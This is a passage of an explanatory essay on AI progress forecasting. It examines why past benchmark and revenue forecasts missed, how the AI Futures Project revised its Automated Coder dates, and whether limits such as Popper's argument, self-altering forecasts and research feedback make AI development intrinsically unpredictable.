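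Forecasters who allow for a model's faults must also guess which way those faults shift its date. Lifland and Halstead mostly allowed for faults that would make the Automated Coder arrive later than the model predicted, but the surprise in November suggested faster progress. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had widened the forecast to allow for errors in both directions, but by August, after the three methods agreed, Kokotajlo had become more confident in the model and moved its date only one month earlier.

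## What do past AI forecasts show about the source of their errors?

In weather forecasting, errors that are consistently in one direction usually come from the model, while errors in both directions usually come from poor starting data or chance. Forecasters have made enough short-range AI predictions since 2021 to apply the same test. Most of these predictions underestimated benchmark scores and revenue, which suggests that forecasters had the wrong model of how fast AI improves. But the forecasts in one large survey erred in both directions, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and many of the errors may have had the same cause.

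### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. The median forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 13% by June 2022, but the best system scored about 50%. Forecasters also underestimated scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool AI.

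A larger tournament followed in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions. The organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions that had outcomes by 2025 and reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what happened.

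| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. General caution about new technology therefore can't explain why the forecasters underestimated AI.

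The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

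The expert forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's long-run trend since 2019. At the more recent pace of 131 days, the horizon would have reached nearly six hours by December, so the experts may have used an outdated growth rate. But their starting value also soon became outdated, because a single new system doubled it within three weeks. That part of the miss looks like initial-condition error, even though it is in the same direction as the other misses.

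*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

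Todd gives two reasons for these errors. The first is that the forecasts used the wrong growth rate. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that they used the wrong type of curve, because Todd had not fully appreciated that low benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially. If a score has risen from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line puts it at 10% after another 18 months, while continued doubling puts it at 32%. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025 and the forecasts improved, which is some evidence that the diagnosis was right.

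The most extreme miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one such problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One early success doesn't prove the median wrong, because a forecaster who gives 2054 as the median may also see a fair chance of success much sooner. But Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

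### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes, as given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
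| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

The average error is −6.6 points. The persistent share, which is the square of the average error divided by the average squared error, is 28%. Four unbiased forecasts with unrelated errors would have a persistent share of 25% on average, because a few random errors rarely cancel out completely. These benchmark forecasts therefore show no clear bias.

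Most respondents had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical forecasters. People who already expected rapid progress made roughly accurate benchmark forecasts, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had predicted far too little progress. This suggests that the tournament's persistent error came from the forecasters' assumptions.

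On FrontierMath, the AI Digest's respondents predicted a record score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting about seven months later, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. More recent data did not help, so the error probably came from the growth assumption, unless the two surveys counted different results as the record.

The AI Digest survey's largest miss was on revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the true figure was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as high.

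Going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion takes 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew 4.75-fold, which is 1.4 times as much. On this calculation, the old data and the wrong growth rate contributed about equally to the miss, with factors of 1.36 and 1.4 that multiply to about 1.9. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to the growth rate, because many respondents said they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

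Errors can also hide each other. Some respondents appear to have started from an outdated SWE-bench score of 55% when the record was already 72%. This should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was still too high.

### *AI 2027* and other forecasts that were too fast

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 31 months. The group later raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, which would mean 22 to 29 months. The later estimate leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been far too high, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

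The result also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions graded in February concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
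| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's forecast, but the SWE-bench score rose by only a fifth of the predicted amount. A single growth rate set too high would not explain this difference, because it would have made every quantity late by the same proportion.

Two of the apparent delays had other causes. Time horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. AI's contribution to research also looked late, mainly because the scenario's starting value was too high. The AI Futures Project explained that when it published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet released its first experiment on coding uplift, in which AI slowed developers down. The project's estimate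 of the uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

These misses are in the same direction, but one came from a faulty graph and another from poor starting data. A persistent error therefore does not always mean the model is wrong.

Other overestimates come from well-known people in the field. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions with known outcomes and marks four as wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site has no named author and chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its sample is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

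Some scorecards don't record the direction of errors. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Readers can't diagnose the cause of the misses from these totals without knowing which forecasts were too high and which were too low.

### One surprise counted many times

The diagnostic works for weather because forecasters can compare hundreds of forecasts made in different conditions. AI forecasts all concern the same few years, and an unexpected advance in training can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

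The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the four AI outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023,

or about 1 in 32,000. If one cause could produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the corresponding figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. A 1-in-12 surprise is weak evidence against anyone's model.

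The forecast errors of 2025 and 2026 may also share a cause. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested that progress had sped up because companies began greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, in 2024. A forecaster who did not foresee this expansion would have underestimated scores in mathematics, coding and computer security alike.

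The forecasts could have been too low because forecasters' models left out a foreseeable change in training methods, or because nobody could have known when the change would come. Either cause would produce the same run of low forecasts. In weather records, chance errors are scattered because different chance events affect each forecast, but a single chance event in AI development can make a whole set of forecasts wrong in the same direction. The record is good evidence that many forecasters assumed growth that was too slow, but not that a better model would have predicted the faster growth.

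### What has moved the forecast dates

Forecasts of advanced AI can't be checked against outcomes yet, but their revisions show what forecasters thought was wrong. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its predicted date for a superhuman coder shifted to three to five years later than before. The table breaks down the five-year shift, which comes from comparing the old and new models using Eli Lifland's parameters and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons.

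| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |

The first change was partly structural, because the old model did not properly allow for software improvements becoming harder to find. It also fixed a bug. The third was entirely structural, since the old model had left out a variable. Structural errors therefore account for up to three of the five years. New evidence that time horizons had grown more slowly than expected accounts for about seven months.

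*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a gradual shift in the forecasters' personal estimates, which moved less abruptly than the models' estimates.

About three months later, evidence moved the dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published its new set of tasks and measured more systems. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one.

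A simple exponential gives the rough size of these two changes. Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to one of three working years takes about 12 doublings. The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower requirement by another six. Both are parameter changes, and lowering the requirement was a judgement prompted by how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, back within the 2027 to 2028 range that the old model had given for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone. The rebuilt model may still be better, since its corrections are sensible, but evidence since then has not shown that its later dates were more accurate.

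New data alone can also move a forecast by many years. An earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which estimates the computing power needed for artificial general intelligence and how AI speeds up research, originally gave a date of 2040. Computing power and software then improved faster than Davidson had expected. The AI Futures Project reports that the same model, with updated figures, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This change is larger than the three to five years that rebuilding the *AI 2027* model produced.

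Researchers' forecasts in surveys have shifted by similar amounts, but for less obvious reasons. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts, which ran both surveys, notes that they were only 14 months apart and that their questions were mostly identical. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so respondents may have changed their minds about AI. But the sample also changed, from about 700 respondents from two publication venues to 2,778 from six.

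An earlier shift went the other way. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, recontacted people who had taken part in 2016 and found that their combined median for human-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. A change of 13 or 14 years in such a survey may therefore not be a response to strong evidence. Some of the change may come from how the answers are processed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

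### Testing models on past data

A more direct way to find structural errors is to give a model only the information available at some earlier date and compare its forecast with what happened next. The developers already know the outcome, so they must also avoid adjusting the model to fit it. No such test has been published for the AI Futures Model or for Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter version of it. Sarma and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI forecasting lacks independent validation of its influential models and has too few resolved forecasts to check whether stated probabilities are right.

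Kwa considered testing the smaller model on data from before 2026, but concluded in the METR note that this is probably not feasible because AI did so little AI research before 2025. To illustrate the problem, the table gives the increase in research output that the model attributes to automation for low and high values of α, the parameter for how much research output depends on labour.

| Share of research tasks that AI does | Increase if α is 0.1 | Increase if α is 0.35 |
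|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 7% | 27% |
| 99% | 58% | 400% |

When AI does 5% of the tasks, the two values of α give research outputs that differ by little more than one percentage point, far too little to detect in rough historical data. At 99% the difference is enormous, so a model could match every year up to 2024 and still be badly wrong about the 2030s.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. However, the comparison covered all 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so it does not show that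 extending a trend would have predicted the AI scores.

Most older AI predictions based on computing power can't yet be checked against what happened, because their dates have not passed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrongly predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, chose dates in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record compared with what others expected at the time, but the later dates look good mainly because they agree with today's forecasts.

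The remaining way to test a forecast is to publish its predictions and wait. *AI 2027* has been tested this way, but only on its first year or so. The AI Futures Model of August 2026 got an early test in November, when AI appeared to be speeding up progress by more than was likely under the model. Such tests will become more informative as AI does more of the research. Once AI does half the tasks, the two values of α in the table imply increases of 7% and 27%, and researchers might be able to measure that difference.

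## Are there limits on AI forecasts that no data or model could remove?

Past AI forecasts can't show whether a better model would have done better, because there is only one history to compare them with. Philosophers and economists have instead made general arguments that certain things about human affairs could not be forecast with any data or model. Several of these arguments apply to AI development, but each limits only some kinds of forecast. For example, an obstacle to predicting when AI will be able to do a given job may not affect predictions of what AI will be able to do by a given year, or of the consequences for society.

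### Predicting a discovery before anyone makes it

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the steps of this argument.

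Most of the argument depends on the second step. Popper justified it by arguing that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted the idea in *After Virtue* (1981) as the first of "four sources of systematic unpredictability in human affairs" (discussed in The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*). The others are decisions people have not yet made, their attempts to outguess each other, and accidents.

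MacIntyre borrows an example from Popper in which a Stone Age forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel, so the prediction is no longer about the future.

The argument applies only to radically new ideas. MacIntyre accepts that Jules Verne could predict flying machines, because the idea combines two familiar ones, a bird and a machine. Forecasters can likewise predict an Automated Coder, because they know what coding is and what it would mean for a machine to do it. But they can't describe the training method that will produce one if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

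Forecasters can also name a problem without knowing its solution. Researchers surveyed in 2024 could estimate when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, without knowing the answer.

MacIntyre tried to strengthen the case with a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church. The theorem shows that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether the statement has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that no computer program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But the theorem only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement. A forecaster doesn't need such a procedure to give many conjectures a 70% chance of being proved by 2030 and have about 70% of them proved by then.

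Popper's argument therefore limits forecasts of capabilities and consequences that depend on new ideas more than it limits forecasts of dates. It doesn't fix how far ahead forecasts can reach, because a detailed forecast fails at the first unforeseen discovery that matters to it, which could come next month or in ten years. The limit applies to a society as a whole, not to every forecaster in it. A company that has secretly found a new training method may be able to predict what its rivals will find next year. For outsiders, not knowing about that method is a practical limit.

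### How steady is the rate of discovery?

A forecaster may know how fast discoveries arrive without being able to say what they will be. Even MacIntyre accepts that assigning more scientists to a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

In AI software, for example, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade. Most of this came from many small improvements, and less from a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Nobody could have listed all those improvements in advance, yet their combined effect was fairly steady.

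The number of discoveries matters because chance delays tend to cancel out over many discoveries. The table gives three invented cases in which improvements arrive randomly and independently, and the forecaster knows the average rate exactly. The average wait is four years in each case.

| Improvements needed | Average rate | Range containing the actual wait 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every four years | 5 months to 9.2 years |
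| 4 | One a year | 1.7 to 6.7 years |
| 100 | 25 a year | 3.5 to 4.5 years |

Even a forecaster with a perfect model would face an intrinsic limit if nothing in the present revealed when the next improvement would come. That limit is severe if a milestone depends on one breakthrough, but mild if it depends on a hundred small, independent advances. The advances would not be independent if, for example, a shortage of chips could delay them all at once. Nobody knows whether the Automated Coder depends on one breakthrough or on many small advances.

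Popper argued against relying on steady rates because a trend, unlike a law, does not hold everywhere and can reverse when the conditions that produced it change. He thought long-range predictions like those of eclipses were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, and AI development is none of these.

Popper was right that a decade of steady progress doesn't guarantee another year of it. But he did not object to conditional predictions, meaning predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold. One example is a forecast of software progress that assumes continued growth in researchers and computing power. Such a forecast may still be wrong, but Popper's argument doesn't show that it must be.

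### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that people would act on any forecast published with enough authority, and that their actions would change the outcome.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which a poll may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. All three asked whether a public forecast could alter events and still come true.

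Suppose people expect an AI milestone in 14 years and invest accordingly. A forecaster privately calculates that this level of investment will produce the milestone in 10 years. But for each year sooner that people expect the milestone, they invest enough extra to bring it forward by half a year.

| Published forecast | Actual wait if people fully believe it | Actual wait if people move halfway towards it |
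|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| 8 years | 7 years | 8.5 years |
| 6 years | 6 years | 8 years |

The forecast of ten years is correct as long as it stays private, but publishing it makes it wrong. A published forecast of six years comes true if everyone believes it.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that some forecast will always match the outcome it leads to, provided the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. The outcome can't be below a forecast at the lower limit or above one at the upper limit. Since the outcome changes without jumping as the forecast rises from one limit to the other, the two must be equal at some point.

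Finding a forecast that will come true once published is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. In the example, if people move only halfway towards the published figure, the forecast that comes true is about 8.7 years instead of six.

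Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a busy road. If everyone follows what they expect others to do and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one does not. AI companies that invest because they expect their rivals to invest resemble the people in a bank run, so a trusted forecast of rapid progress could help bring that progress about.

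The assumption that outcomes change continuously is also doubtful. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that critics such as Henshel think this assumption misrepresents how societies react and conclude that the 1954 result rarely applies. Suppose an AI milestone is four years away, but governments will impose a five-year pause if a trusted forecast puts it less than five years away. Any forecast under five years then delays the milestone to nine years, while any other forecast leaves it at four, so no single published date can come true. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

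*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomising the forecast solves the problem of the jumps in a limited sense. In the example, the forecaster could publish a figure just under five years a fifth of the time and exactly five years otherwise. The outcomes would average 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 years, which matches the average forecast, but every forecast would be wrong by one year or by four. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass much stricter tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also has to learn from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes, but an AI milestone arrives only once.

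Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies rules that score forecasts against what happens. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecast has only a bounded influence on the outcome, some rules make it best to report something very close to a forecast that comes true. No rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes, as when a forecaster assigns probabilities to many possible years.

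Sarma and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and that pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment. Forecasts can also prompt regulation that changes the course of development in unintended ways. They do not estimate how large these effects are.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's historical example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry later used it as a baseline for planning, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They distinguish learning, which improves a prediction by fitting it to present conditions, from steering, which changes those conditions to suit the prediction. Moore's law held for so long partly because of steering, so it is weaker evidence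 that technology naturally advances at a predictable pace. AI software is better evidence because it had no comparable industry-wide plan.

The tendency of forecasts to alter their own outcomes limits forecasts that people can read and act on. It doesn't make AI development unpredictable to someone who keeps their forecast private and knows how everyone else will behave. The limit applies to forecasts of dates and consequences, mainly when people have enough time to react. A forecast of next month's benchmark scores will hardly affect them, but a forecast for five years ahead could influence how many data centres companies build.

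### Accidents, decisions and averages

MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability concern particular people and events. People can't predict their own decisions before making them. An outside observer might be able to predict those decisions, but the observer also has decisions still to make, and these could affect the person being observed. This argument fails if the observer has no influence on that person, just as the problem of self-altering forecasts disappears when the forecast stays private.

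People also try to predict their rivals while hiding their own plans. An AI company may conceal the size of its next training run. If it has already decided, outsiders face a practical limit, because the information exists but they lack it. There may be no plan to discover yet if the company is waiting to see what its rivals do.

MacIntyre's examples of accidents include Napoleon's cold at Waterloo, which led him to delegate command. A similar accident in AI might be a fire at a chip factory or a chance conversation that leads to a new training method. MacIntyre did not think that this unpredictability requires true randomness. Computers that follow fixed rules still could not foresee their own decisions, and a power failure could still disrupt them.

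He acknowledged having no proof that such things must stay unpredictable. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) rejects three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle, saying that the arguments don't fit the practice of contemporary social science.

The average effect of accidents may be predictable even if the accidents themselves are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 4 July 2040, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Xu and colleagues similarly say that researchers studying complex systems can sometimes work out the statistical pattern of responses but not the size of any one response.

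Averages are predictable only if chance events cancel out. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the share of heads will almost certainly be within two percentage points of 50%. Now suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red and one blue ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of red balls also settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, because each early draw changes the odds of all later ones.

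AI development probably has some features of both games. Total spending on chips depends on many separate decisions, and some of their errors cancel out. But a training method that works well attracts researchers and specialised chips, which make it work better still. An early accident could therefore determine which method the whole field uses, and averaging over later events wouldn't remove its effect.

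The urn also becomes more predictable as the game goes on. Once 100 draws have produced 70 red balls, the final share of red will very probably be between 60% and 78%. The outcome was intrinsically unpredictable at the start, but a forecaster can predict it fairly well after those draws. Some of the accidents that determine how AI develops may likewise have already happened.

When several companies are competing to reach a milestone, some accidents have less effect on forecasts of when it will be reached. Suppose five companies each have an independent 40% chance of reaching it by 2030. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If one company collapses, the chance falls only to 87%. The collapse would matter much more to a forecast of which company gets there first. But if all five need chips from the same factory, a fire there could delay them all.

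Accidents and decisions therefore limit forecasts of AI's consequences the most, because those consequences depend on who controls the technology and what they do with it. This can limit even forecasts made only months ahead. Forecasts of dates are less affected, except by events that hit the whole industry, such as a war or a government ban. A forecast that takes policy as given leaves out the possibility of a ban, but a ban could still happen.

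### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, better systems lead to faster research, which leads to still better systems. Genewein and colleagues explain that this could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the systems improve. They warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

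How much this matters depends on the kind of forecast. Let x be the level of AI capability on some scale, and compare two rules:

exponential growth: dx/dt = 0.1x

hyperbolic growth: dx/dt = 0.1x²

Both rules give a growth rate of about 10% a year when x is 1. The table shows two runs of each rule, one starting at 1 and the other at 1.01.

| Years from now | Gap between exponential runs | Gap between hyperbolic runs |
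|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 2% |
| 9 | 1% | 11% |
| 9.8 | 1% | 98% |

Under hyperbolic growth, an initial 1% difference grows to almost a factor of two, mostly in the last year. But the lower run reaches every level only 36 days after the higher one, because once it gets to 1.01 it follows exactly the same path. The exponential runs are also 36 days apart.

This kind of feedback makes it very hard to predict how capable AI will be on a given date close to the take-off, but it doesn't make the date of a milestone any more sensitive to the starting level. With such feedback, a company 36 days ahead of its rival would be 1% more capable today and almost twice as capable after 9.8 years, which could matter a great deal if the two compete for power or markets.

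Real growth can't follow the hyperbolic rule indefinitely, because the rule gives an infinite level after ten years. Genewein and colleagues point out that obstacles usually slow such growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research. If both runs level off at the same ceiling, the gap between them closes again. Sarma and colleagues add that automating more research may not speed up progress, because it may take more automation just to maintain the present pace.

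If a model or its parameters misrepresent these obstacles, its forecast date could be off by years. Better evidence could correct such mistakes, so at least part of the uncertainty about feedback is practical. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI research is automated.

Feedback also strengthens Popper's argument. A weak chess player can confidently predict losing to a champion without being able to predict the champion's moves. People might likewise predict that a more capable AI will solve a problem without knowing how it will do so or what else the solution will make possible. If AI made research ten times faster, the discoveries of an ordinary five years would arrive in six months. Forecasts of consequences that now stay accurate for five years might then stay accurate for only six months.

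AI systems may also become better forecasters, which would extend the practical limit. But Popper's claim applies to any predictor, so an AI system couldn't foresee its own radically new ideas either. Some consequences remain predictable because physical laws will still apply. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent.

### What smooth models can't show

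The fixed 36-day delay comes from the two growth rules and isn't evidence about AI development. Running either rule from slightly different starting points can't reveal an intrinsic limit, just as it couldn't with the coding uplift model.

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model is more detailed, but software efficiency is the only quantity in it whose later values depend on its earlier ones. The forecaster supplies the paths of computing power and the number of researchers. A model that runs in continuous time without randomness needs at least three interacting variables to be chaotic, as in Lorenz's 1963 model. Kwa's model has only one, so it can't be chaotic at any parameter values.

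The 15-nanosecond test of the *AI 2027* model was no more informative, because the small shift in the model's most likely date came from *AI 2027*'s choice of curves.

Adding one rule to a smooth model can make it extremely sensitive. This could happen to the coding uplift forecast, with its five-month doubling time and target of 20, if a government planned to review AI policy in exactly ten months and impose a four-year pause only if uplift had reached 5 by then.

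| Present uplift | When uplift reaches 5 | Automated Coder without the rule | Automated Coder with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 4 days before the review | 21 months | 69 months |
| 1.98 | 4 days after the review | 21 months | 21 months |

The two starting values give dates about nine days apart without the rule and four years apart with it. Past measurements of uplift can't show which version is right, because the rule has not yet had any effect.

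The four-year gap in the sensitive version comes entirely from an invented rule, so it isn't evidence of an intrinsic limit either. Even if the rule were real, a forecaster who knew it and could measure uplift precisely enough would get the date right. To find out whether AI development contains such turning points, forecasters would need to study how governments and companies make these decisions.
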